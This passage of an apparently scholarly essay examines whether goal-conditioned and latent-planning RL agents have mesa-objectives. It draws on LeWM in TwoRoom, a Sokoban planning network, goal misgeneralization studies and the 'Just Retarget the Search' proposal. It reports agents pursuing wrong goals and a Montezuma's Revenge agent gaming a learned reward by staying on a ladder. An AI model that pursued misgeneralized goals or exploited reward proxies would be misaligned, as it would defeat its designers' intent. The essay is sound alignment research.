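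A more decisive test would use vectors that don't belong to any state, such as those between ψ(g) and ψ(h). The experimenter would freeze all the networks, use the critic to calculate which actions score highest for each vector, and predict where the agent should end up. If the similarity guides the agent, the agent should go to the predicted places, and its destination should change when the predictions do. An actor that uses embeddings as labels would not be expected to follow the critic's predictions for a vector it had never encountered.

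The test would also need a control for unfamiliar inputs. At the fork, where φ(s,left) was (0.2, 0.9) and φ(s,right) was (0.8, 0.3), adding (1, 1) to the goal embedding raises both scores by 1.1, so it shouldn't affect the choice. Adding (−1, 1) is a change of the same size, but it raises the score for left by 0.7 and lowers the score for right by 0.5. If both changes disrupted the agent equally, it would probably be reacting to an unfamiliar vector rather than to the similarity.

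An actor that receives only the commanded goal has no goal embedding to change, so an experimenter would have to look for the goal in its hidden layers. Testing whether the similarity drives behavior is easier with latent planners, which compare predicted embeddings with the goal embedding each time they choose an action.

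## When the similarity and the goal come apart, which does the agent pursue?

A latent planner follows the similarity. In one simple two-room task, such an agent often settles in a spot that is close to the goal by its learned distance but far by the actual route, and stays there until time runs out. When researchers changed only how the agent measures distance between embeddings, it reached the goal nearly every time. One can describe the trapped agent as wanting the goal and misjudging the distance, as wanting a low distance and getting one, or as wanting nothing, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which description is right.

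### How a latent planner chooses

A latent planner has no actor, so it searches for a plan each time it has to act. One example is LeWM, which Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LeWorldModel*. Its encoder turns an image into an embedding, and its predictor computes the next embedding from the current one and an action. They trained the encoder and predictor on recorded images and actions, without goals or rewards. The training penalised wrong predictions. It also kept the embeddings spread out, because otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same embedding.

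To use the trained model, someone supplies a picture of the goal. In the set-up that You, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, the agent then goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal picture into embeddings.
2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, each 25 steps long.
3. For each sequence, the predictor works out, five steps at a time, the embedding of the situation the agent would end up in.
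4. The planner gives each sequence a cost, ‖ẑ − ψ(g)‖², where ẑ is the predicted final embedding. A lower cost means a greater similarity.
5. It keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, draws 300 new ones that resemble them, and scores those. It does 30 rounds of this.
6. The agent carries out the average of the last 30 sequences, takes a new image and starts again.

This cost compares a predicted state with the goal, so it resembles the ψ-similarity more than a contrastive agent's score for an action. The agent also uses the cost directly in every decision, so changing it changes the agent's choices without retraining.

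### Trapped in TwoRoom

In the TwoRoom task, a dot has to move from one room to another through a doorway. This should be easy, because the image depends only on the dot's position. For each test, You and colleagues took a start and a goal from the same recorded run, 25, 50 or 75 steps apart, and gave the agent twice that many steps to reach the goal. It succeeded 91% of the time at 25 steps, 66% at 50 and 27% at 75. In every failed run, it got stuck in one area.

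To find out why, You and colleagues placed the dot at each of 1,882 positions, encoded the images and calculated each one's cost for a given goal. For one goal, they compared these costs with the length of the shortest route to it. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the rank correlation was 0.91. Over the whole map it was −0.17, so lower-cost positions were, if anything, slightly further away. The maps also had low-cost regions far from the goal, where the agent got trapped. Three failed runs ended 93, 109 and 83 pixels from the goal by the shortest route, at positions with costs among the lowest 5%, 30% and 3% on the map.

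This can happen when the embeddings form a horseshoe. Suppose the positions along a corridor are embedded on five-sixths of a circle of radius 10, with the goal at one end. The other end is 52 units from the goal along the horseshoe but only 10 units across the gap, so its cost is 10² = 100. An agent that starts there must pass the point directly opposite the goal, where the cost peaks at 400, before the cost falls towards 0. Any plan that covers less than four-fifths of the route therefore ends at a higher cost than staying put.

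### The same embeddings with a different distance

LeWM's embeddings seem to curve similarly through their 192 dimensions, so You et al. measured distance along the curve. They encoded 5,000 training images and linked two of them if each was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The search then minimised the length of the shortest path through these links from the predicted embedding to the goal embedding. With the same encoder, predictor and search method, the agent succeeded 99.8%, 100% and 94.6% of the time at the three distances.

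The gain came from measuring distance along paths, since success was 87%, 69% and 41% when the same 5,000 points were kept but the distances between them were measured in straight lines. Searching four times as many candidates with the original cost function raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points. The new cost function also improved results on other tasks, though less completely where the agent had to handle objects. With the most distant goals, success rose from 35% to 51% for moving a cube and from 13% to 28% for pushing a T-shaped block.

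The links can also mislead the agent. In one retrained model, one of the three graphs had two links that went through the wall. The agent succeeded on only 16% of the trips whose shortest path used those links, compared with 96% of the other trips on that graph.

### Exact predictions can make things worse

The agent might also fail because it predicts badly. To test this, You and colleagues replaced the predictor with the simulator, so that the planner scored the real outcome of each action sequence. The agent then solved every TwoRoom trip with the graph cost, but with the original cost its success rate fell from 92% to 84%, from 65% to 58% and from 24% to 19%. Each figure comes from 100 trips and one random seed, so the drops are only modest evidence, though success fell in all three cases.

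At the shortest distance, the agent failed on 16 trips when given exact predictions, including 11 it had completed with the learned predictor. On those 11, it stopped beside the doorway, 32 to 68 pixels from the goal. Moving towards the goal from there would have raised the true cost before lowering it. The learned predictor's errors may have made the cost of advancing appear lower than it was, which would have offset the misleading true cost. On the cube and block tasks, however, exact predictions usually helped.

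Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, ran a similar test with a simulated robot arm. They gave the planner exact predictions and the true physical distances of the hand and the objects from the target. The planner looked five steps ahead and succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. Useful actions, such as moving the gripper into position, can increase the distance at first, so even a correct distance can mislead a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead. With a learned predictor and embedding distances, giving the arm subgoals five steps ahead, taken from an expert's run, raised success from 30% to 76%. Some of the trouble in TwoRoom may therefore come from making 25-step plans for goals 75 steps away.

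### Walls, detours and learned distances

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) also studied LeWM in TwoRoom. The average distance between embeddings stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart, and it fell slightly beyond 120. An agent minimizing embedding distance could therefore reduce it by moving away from a distant goal, and in 26 of 37 failed runs the agent finished further from the goal than it had started. Inaccurate prediction did not cause the failures. Even 75 steps ahead, the predictor's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

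The original cost also didn't account for the wall. For positions equally far apart, it was 4% lower on average when the wall lay between them. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps separated two images in a recorded run, and its estimates were 24% higher when the wall lay between the positions. Using these estimates as the planner's cost raised the success rate from 26% to 98% for goals 100 steps away. Using the straight-line distance between decoded dot positions gave 88%, although it predicted spatial distance more accurately than the network's estimates did.

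But which cost worked better depended on the predictor. With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, the learned cost raised success only from 14% to 34%, whereas the decoded positions raised it to 70%. That predictor drifted towards embeddings unlike those of real images, and the small network handled them badly. All of these results come from one environment, with one training run per model.

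The same problem occurs with a different encoder, one trained on general images. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) used such an encoder, and their planner succeeded in 4 of 23 cases where the wall blocked the straight path to the goal. They then added a small network that adjusts the embeddings before the planner compares them, and trained it on the planner's own runs. With this network, the planner succeeded in 22 of 23 cases.

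In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) had already tried to train the encoder so that distances between embeddings measure progress. They made the negative distance between the embeddings of a state and a goal approximate the state's value for an agent that receives a penalty of 1 at every step until it reaches the goal. In a wall task with small steps, success rose from 55% with a standard model to 63% with the ordinary distance and 71% with a quasimetric. In a maze, it fell from 54% to 49% with the ordinary distance but rose to 63% with the quasimetric.

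Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that the learned distances are probably less accurate for pairs of states that are far apart. Training rarely samples such pairs, and discounting makes the value nearly flat far from the goal. If γ is 0.99, moving one step closer improves the value by 0.91 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.05 when it is 300 steps away. Small errors in the embeddings can easily hide a difference of that size.

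### Three descriptions of the trapped agent

When the agent sits in the far corner, one could say that it wants to reach the goal but is wrong about the distance, or that it wants a low estimated distance and has found one. A sceptic could say that it wants nothing, and that a search simply returned the lowest estimate it found.

Behaviour can't show whether an agent is rewarded for being at g but judges distance poorly, or is rewarded for a low cost and plans well, because both combinations produce the same movements. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a policy can't be split uniquely into a reward and a method of planning for it, and that watching the agent in more environments doesn't help.

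We can inspect a latent planner's internals, so we know what it minimises. But the program contains only a function and a procedure for finding low values, so inspecting it doesn't tell us whether the function estimates something the agent wants or is itself what the agent wants. The three descriptions do lead us to expect somewhat different results when someone changes part of the agent.

If the agent pursues a low distance, exact predictions should help it find one, even if it then reaches the goal less often. That fits the drop in success in TwoRoom quite well. If the agent pursues the goal, better predictions should usually help it get there, but they may not if its distances are still wrong. The drop is therefore mild evidence that the agent pursues a low distance.

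The claim that the trapped agent is succeeding is harder to defend. The cost is zero at the goal, so an agent that wanted the lowest possible distance would want to be there too. The agent that stopped among the lowest-cost 30% of positions did badly even by this measure. (Bastankhah and colleagues' case was different because they gave some patches the goal's own embedding, so a detour to one could score as well as reaching the goal.) In TwoRoom, the cost is lowest at the right destination but guides the agent there poorly. Someone could reply that the agent wants a low distance and isn't good at finding one, but that agent would also be failing to get what it wants.

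Replacing the straight-line distance in the agent's cost function with a more accurate graph distance does not show what the agent wants, because three interpretations predict the same movements. If the agent wants to reach the goal, the graph corrects its estimate of the distance, and it should go there. If it wants a low straight-line distance, the change gives it a new desire, and its later success is not evidence about the old one. If it wants nothing, the search now minimises a different function.

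Still, the first description is simpler. It attributes one goal to the agent under the original cost, the graph and the faulty graph, and explains the failures as mistakes about the route, while the second needs a new desire for each cost. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity isn't enough to identify an agent's true reward from its behaviour, so this argument is weak on its own. But the agent's internals give it some support, because the goal embedding stayed in place through all these changes.

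Replanning gives LeWM new images but doesn't change its cost. With a goal 75 steps away, it has time for six plans, and once it is trapped, it keeps starting from fresh images of the same area. A person who wanted to be in the other room and had misjudged the distance would eventually notice that she wasn't arriving, but LeWM has no way to infer from these images that its cost is wrong. The embeddings contain the information needed to correct the distance, since Singh could read the dot's position from them almost perfectly with a linear formula, but the search doesn't use it.

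This indifference is expected if the agent wants a low distance or wants nothing. A defender of the first description could compare the cost to a visual illusion in which two lines still look unequal after someone measures them. But a person can act on the measurement, and LeWM can't.

The planner that Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained comes closer to correcting itself. It started near the goal, where the original cost worked well. The added network learned from successful runs to give later images a lower cost than earlier ones, and the planner then started from further away. The network also learned by comparing failed runs with successful ones. If this learning procedure counts as part of the agent, it makes good sense to say that the agent wanted the goal and had been wrong about the distance, because what it learned depended on whether it reached the goal.

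The sceptic can accept every one of these results, since the search always does what its cost function and predictor make it do. This makes the third description safe but not very useful. The sceptic has to run the calculation to predict where the agent will go, whereas someone who says that the agent is heading for g and misjudges distances across walls can predict many of its trips, including failures. That is a reason to describe the agent in terms of goals, though it leaves open whether a planner like this is a mesa-optimizer.

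### Mistaken by what standard?

The trapped agent can be wrong about the distance only if some standard makes it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories derive such standards from functions. A latent planner's function could come from its designers' intentions, its training, or its own use of the cost function, and whether the agent is wrong depends on which of these we choose.

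The designers included the distance to guide the agent to the goal, so a low cost far from the goal is an error. You and colleagues apply this standard when they call the distant low-cost regions spurious. But the standard depends on the designers' purpose, which is outside the agent. If someone used the same networks only to find situations whose embeddings resemble a given picture's embedding, the far corner could be a correct answer.

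LeWM's training provides a standard for its predictions, which are wrong if they differ from the embeddings the encoder later produces. It provides no standard for the distance between two remote positions, because the training involved no goals, rewards or travel times. If training sets the standard, then the trapped agent isn't mistaken about the distance. Destrade and colleagues trained their encoder to make distances match values, so it is in error when a long distance doesn't match. Two agents with identical weights but different training could therefore differ in whether they are making an error. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that teleosemantic theories are controversial because they make the content of present thoughts depend on history.

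One could extend the history to include the engineers, who may have kept this cost because it got agents to nearby goals. The cost would then have the function of guiding agents to goals after all, or perhaps only to nearby ones. The history fits both functions equally well, just as training on yellow cheese fitted both cheese and yellow things as the goal. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls this indeterminacy one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content, which include teleological theories.

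A narrower standard is to judge what the agent prefers by how it uses the cost. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, replayed runs in which LeWM had failed to move a cube to its target. In one, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm away, while another candidate would have left it 1.5 cm away and succeeded. Yet when they encoded the real outcomes, the failed one had a cost of 207 and the better one a cost of 345. The agent's search is set up only to minimize the cost, so by this standard it preferred the failed outcome, though its designers would call that an error. In another run, changing only the appearance of the scene, without moving the arm, cube or target, altered the plan and made it fail.

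In another failure, the agent chose the worse plan even by its own measure, on which lower scores are better. The predictor forecast a score of 3 for the chosen plan and 55 for the alternative, but the real outcomes scored 227 and 81. The encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly, so the error was in the predictor's forecasts.

The agent's own use makes some bad predictions count as errors, but not the misleading distances that trap it in TwoRoom. The evaluation program, not LeWM, checks for arrival and ends the run when the dot is close enough to the goal. If the agent checked for itself whether it had arrived, and revised its distances when it hadn't, its own use would make those misleading distances count as errors too.

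## Is the similarity a mesa-objective?

Under the original definition, the similarity is usually not a mesa-objective. A mesa-objective is the criterion a trained model uses in a search it learned through training. A latent planner searches for a high similarity, but programmers wrote that search. In an agent with a separate actor, the similarity is a training signal for the actor rather than a search criterion. The best-studied network that learned to plan by itself plays the puzzle game Sokoban and has no similarity score.

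### Purposes and goals

The term "mesa-objective" comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. This definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so behaviour alone can't make it an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Its designer optimized it to hold water by searching through possible designs and choosing one that did.

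Training a neural network is a search through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. Training may find a network that runs its own search, which they call a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"). The criterion its search uses is the mesa-objective. Unlike the base objective, which programmers choose, the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to work in training.

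One example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and both would earn the same reward during training. If someone later paints the doors blue and leaves other red objects around, an agent that learned to seek red things will skilfully go to the wrong place.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines a system's behavioural objective as the one an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. Even a bottle cap has one, but it is just to behave like a bottle cap, which isn't informative. A mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective should be more informative, because its search keeps selecting actions that serve the mesa-objective.

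### Four designs compared

| Design | What searches | What it searches over | Where the objective sits | What training produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with a list of actions | A line of code that picks the highest score | The available actions | In the critic's score for the commanded goal | The score, but not the search |
| Actor trained on the critic's score | The training procedure; no known search afterwards | The actor's weights | In the critic, outside the trained actor | The critic and the actor, but no known mesa-objective |
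| Latent planner | A procedure that the designers wrote | Sequences of actions | In the distance from the predicted embedding to the goal embedding | The embeddings and predictions, but not the search or the distance formula |
| Recurrent network with no goal input | The network's own repeated computation | Routes for the agent and the boxes | Apparently in the plan and the weights that build it | The search and whatever objective it has |

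The critic with a list of actions is an optimizer only if picking the largest of four numbers counts as a search. An image classifier similarly scores each label, often by taking the dot product of an image vector and a label vector, and outputs the highest-scoring label. Yet Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. One difference is that the critic's score forecasts where an action leads. But the agent gets that forecast ready-made from training and doesn't consider what it would do next, so this is at most a very shallow search.

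In the second design, the critic's score is the actor's base objective, which is unusual because the score is itself learned. The trained actor no longer uses the critic, so as far as the design shows, it resembles the bottle cap in that training optimized it to get high scores, but it doesn't search for them.

The actor could in principle have learned to search in its hidden layers, but the number of layers limits how long that search can be, since information passes through each layer only once. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) makes the same point about transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer can't run a search that needs more consecutive steps per output than its layers allow. A short search could still fit, so the architecture alone doesn't show whether a particular actor searches.

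Using a learned score as the objective for further training carries its own risk, because a value differs from a reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned function gave high rewards for states close to success, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Suppose standing there earns 0.9 per step, while finishing the level earns 1 and ends the game. With γ at 0.99, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, compared with at most 1 for finishing.

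A standard contrastive actor avoids this mistake because it compares the scores of actions rather than adding them up over time. An agent that treated the same scores as rewards could make the mistake if it were able to stay near the goal but not at it.

### The planner that its designers built

Of the first three designs, the latent planner is most clearly an optimizer, since it searches for a low-cost sequence of actions. But in a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar system as an optimizer by design: TreeQN, a network that looks ahead through a tree of possible actions. A mesa-optimizer would have to learn such a search, and LeWM, the planner that got stuck in the two-room task, did not learn its search.

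LeWM was also trained without goals, so its distance could not have learned to stand in for a base objective of reaching them. Still, nobody chose which positions would get a low cost. The programmers wrote the formula ‖ẑ − ψ(g)‖², but training determined the embeddings that go into it, and the resulting costs were low in some places far from the goal. The original worry about mesa-optimizers was partly that a capable search might use a criterion nobody had chosen, and a planner with a handwritten search can have that problem too.

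*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a search algorithm's heuristic, which decides what to examine next, from its value function, which chooses the final plan. The route-finding algorithm A* examines partial routes in order of the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. It compares complete routes by their actual lengths, so a poor estimate may waste time without deciding the outcome. LeWM uses the same cost both to decide which sequences to refine and to choose which plan to carry out. The similarity looks like a heuristic because it estimates the distance left, but it also serves as an objective.

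### A network that learned to plan

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network, called DRC, has three layers of memory cells arranged like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. It runs through all three layers three times before every move. It sees the board, including the targets, but receives no commanded goal. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the reward was 10 for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. The network had no built-in planning algorithm or model of the game.

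The network's behaviour already suggested planning. It solves more levels if it sees the opening position several times before it has to move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that it also paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute, and that training had encouraged this habit.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside an agent's network. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To find the plans, they trained probes, which are linear classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. One probe used the 32 numbers for a square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto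 that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the plans they decoded became more accurate as it waited.

They then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For walking, the edits succeeded between 90.1% and 98.8% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for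 random vectors. For boxes, they succeeded 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6% of the time in the three layers, compared with 31.5%, 30.9% and 4.1% for random vectors.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker. It was mostly examples in which the network seemed to form a direct route and then replace it with a feasible one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same type. They found that it stores its plans in individual channels, each of which holds one number per square. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means that the box will go right when it gets there. Of the 96 channels, 59 stored paths. When the researchers erased the information these channels carried from one step to the next, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%,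 while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it, leaving room for an alternative. When two paths compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In one level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They also found the path channels, the weights that extend them and the competition between paths in four more separately trained networks.

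This seems enough for the first requirement, because the network learned in training to evaluate several routes, discard some and select one.

### Looking for the goal apart from the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network settles the question of whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues also call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. But they describe what they identified as "sort of a value function", and the second requirement is harder to assess.

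The researchers' candidate for the value function is the activity in the path channels. High activity on a square describes where a box will go, and it also helps the network select that route over others, much as a value would. This resembles Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct. Because the same activity plays both roles, the researchers haven't found a goal separate from the plan.

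Eight other channels mostly mark where the targets are, though some also mark the boxes or the agent. A map of the targets is not itself a goal, even though these channels look like the best place to find a separate one. The targets act as destinations here because the weights extend paths from them. The objective may therefore lie in how the network uses this information, which would make it "explicitly represented" only in a rather loose sense.

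The interventions changed the agent's routes or its next moves, but not its destination. In the successful trials by Bush and colleagues, the agent still put every box on a target. This suggests that the plan can change while whatever determines the destination stays the same, but it doesn't show where in the network the destination is determined. A direct test would be to delete one target from the network's internal map, leave it on the board, and see whether the plans stop going there. The experimenter would also have to block the signals that go directly from the board image to the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues hope later research will be able to identify a model's goal.

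One of their experiments does show a difference between the network's apparent goal and what it computes. The level had one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and the network started with both partly planned. When two squares were missing from each route, the network chose the longer one. When a third square was also missing from the longer route, it chose the shorter one. The path channels evidently don't track length. The network normally chooses short routes only because their two ends meet sooner.

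An observer watching ordinary levels would conclude that the network's objective includes saving steps, which its reward encourages. The longer route incurs at least 0.6 more in step penalties, but the plan's activity doesn't reflect this. The network has a separate output that estimates its future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably counts the squares in the plan, but it doesn't choose the moves. So the network's behavioural objective in ordinary levels includes saving steps, which its search doesn't represent.

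### What a goal input leaves open

A goal-conditioned agent can still have a goal problem of this kind, even though its goal comes from outside and anyone can read it. The commanded goal is an input, and training determines what the agent does with it.

Suppose an agent receives a picture of a door and has to go to that door, and all the doors in training are red. It could learn to ignore the picture and go to whatever is red, or to use the picture but match only its colour. Either agent would do perfectly in training. With a picture of a blue door, the first would still go to something red, while the second might go to a blue vase. The second responds to the new picture but still misreads it, so checking that an agent responds to its input doesn't show that it learned the intended goal. Training with many different goals makes it hard to succeed by ignoring the input, but it rules out a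 misreading only if the goals differ in ways that make that misreading fail.

A critic can use the goal even when the policy doesn't. *VaDar* (2026) reports a test on Tool-Hang, a simulated robot task, in which the critics received subgoals but the policy did not. This agent learned more smoothly and ended with a higher success rate than one whose policy also received the subgoals. In such an agent, the critic's goal embeddings affect training, but the policy has no goal input that it could follow or misinterpret.

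The standard demonstration that an agent can learn the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a platform video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental evidence that an agent can stay capable in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the CoinRun agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, but learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin had been during training. Giving it a picture of a coin as its commanded goal would probably not have helped, because the picture would have been the same in every level.

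Later studies examined more closely which goal an agent learns. In one early experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze learned to follow the colour more than the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and traced it to the colour channel of the image in which the agent had learned to detect the object.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Some learned to pursue one object, such as a red cross, and others were then trained on a second object. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 kinds of test maze, one for every pair of 24 objects. The training didn't require sensible choices in these mazes, but the choices were fairly consistent, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown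 and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

The agents also still pursued features they had learned to pursue in the first stage after the second, even if the second object didn't have them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's other feature, so an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would care less about rings than one without the earlier training on red. A goal-conditioned agent might similarly keep a preference from its early training that competes with its commanded goal.

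Low reward alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong goal, since the agent may be unable to achieve the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests for this difference in levels where the true goal and a likely substitute require different behavior. It scores each policy on the substitute goal, using a reward that was never used in training. The results suggest that the policies that failed at the true goal could still pursue the substitute. The paper proposes training agents to minimize their worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got there.

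### Whether search should be required

None of these experiments had to show that the agent searches. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure by the model's capabilities and the goal its behaviour fits, and explicitly says that the model need not represent a goal internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also applies the idea to policies that don't plan with an explicit model. It uses planning agents mainly as an illustration. If an agent plans for the wrong reward, better predictions can make its behaviour worse because it pursues that reward more competently.

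Evan Hubinger defended the requirement in an interview on the podcast AXRP. He argued that a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective and one that follows rules of thumb can behave identically in training but may behave very differently elsewhere. To predict which kind training will produce, we need to know what each looks like inside, including how simple it is. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that training mostly selects networks for their behaviour. Hubinger agreed, but replied that behaviour in training can't determine which of two networks is selected if both behave the same there.

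Brown and Young's results weaken this argument somewhat. They predicted their agents' choices in new mazes from the training history, using a model with a few hidden variables and without identifying any search in the networks. But they could fit that model to the behaviour of 298 similar agents, which is practical for small mazes and much less so for large systems. Their agents' consistent preferences also seem to be just what someone worried about unintended goals should care about, whether or not a search produces them.

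It is also unclear what counts as search. NicholasKees and janus point out that people often don't compare complete solutions. They look for constraints, such as a threat in chess that every good plan must deal with, and a network might do the same without ever representing a candidate solution. A small forerunner of the Sokoban work, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes a network that solves mazes by blocking off dead ends until only the route between two points remains, without ever comparing two complete routes. The write-up calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", although its only possible objective is to connect two points. Counting it would make the definition broader than its wording suggests, but excluding it would leave out a network that reliably finds paths to any goal in the maze.

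Knowing a lot about the environment isn't the same as searching, either. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently competent goal-conditioned policy contains an accurate model of its environment. They command the agent to achieve either of two incompatible goals, and its choice reveals which one is more achievable. From many such choices, they recover each probability P that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

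√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the number of subgoals the agent can achieve in sequence, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. If an agent is perfect at sequences of 51 subgoals, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1. But the proof only concerns what someone can work out from the policy, so it would apply equally to an enormous lookup table with the right entries, however the policy computes its actions. The proof also assumes that the agent is competent at its commanded goals, so we can't use it to tell whether an agent has replaced them with others.

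Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. Requiring search still seems useful for judging how dangerous a wrong objective is, because an agent that searches can find new ways to achieve its objective in situations that training never covered. But the requirement excludes too much for deciding whether an agent pursues the wrong thing at all, since the CoinRun agent would be a problem whether or not it searches.

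Dropping the search requirement would let many trained actors count as having objectives, but it wouldn't make the similarity their objective. Where the critic is accurate, an actor that reliably takes the highest-scoring action also maximises the occupancy of g. Its behaviour fits both objectives equally well, and an actor that doesn't search has no internal criterion that would show which one it has.

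## Can the agent be redirected by changing its goal embedding?

Replacing a goal-conditioned agent's goal embedding will usually make it pursue the new goal, provided that it uses the embedding to choose its actions and has trained on similar goals. Researchers have also redirected a maze-solving network, which has no goal input, by editing its internal activity, but this worked less reliably. Both are forms of retargeting, which means replacing an agent's goal while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. Retargeting interests alignment researchers because it might let people correct a system that has learned the wrong objective.

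### Just retarget the search

The post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a trained system contains a search process that can work towards many different targets. It also assumes that the system's internal concepts roughly match the ones people use, an idea known as natural abstractions. With good enough tools for reading a network's internals, people could then take three steps:

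1. Find the system's internal concept for the target they want, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

If this worked, the objective that training had produced would no longer matter, because someone would have overwritten it. People would still have to choose a good target, and the method isn't robust enough for a superintelligence, according to the post, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. According to the post, people would probably also have to write the target in the system's own concepts and retarget the system repeatedly during training, before a half-formed search could cause trouble.

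### Objections and replies

One commenter doubted that the systems that matter will contain such a search, partly because searching takes far more computation than following rules of thumb. If a system considers ten plans and chooses the best, most of its behaviour depends on whatever produced the ten. Someone who changed only the goal used in the final choice would still be choosing among plans made for the old goal. Training can produce a search, as it did in the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. But that network solved only one kind of puzzle, and nobody has found a separate goal in it to replace.

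Another objection is that a good search relies on shortcuts that suit only one goal. The chess program Stockfish combines search with specialised rules for judging which positions are winning. If someone retargeted it to maximise its number of pawns, the search would still run, but those rules and its table of solved endgames would be useless. The post's author replied that general methods can produce shortcuts for many goals. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance as an estimate of the path length between any two points. Such estimates work for A*, but less well for a planner like LeWM, which also uses its estimate to choose the final plan.

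Commenters also asked which search to retarget, since a capable system might run searches for many subgoals, and another part of it must set those subgoals. The author proposed changing only the outermost search and letting the system keep setting its own subgoals. The sceptical commenter found that design plausible but expected real systems to be more specialised.

Another worry is that the method needs nearly complete interpretability, while other safety schemes can use weaker tools. For example, in a debate between two AI systems, one could point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody understands the rest of its network. The post argues that if its assumptions fail, the other schemes will suffer too, and that a system without a retargetable search might be less dangerous anyway. This doesn't really answer the worry, because the assumptions could hold while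 interpretability tools remain poor.

### When the goal has its own input

In a goal-conditioned agent, all three steps are easy. The encoder turns a picture of the new goal into an embedding, and the designers know where the embedding goes because they built the input for it. LeWM fits the proposal almost literally, since it searches for plans that end near whatever embedding someone supplies. (With an actor that receives the commanded goal directly, one would replace that input instead.)

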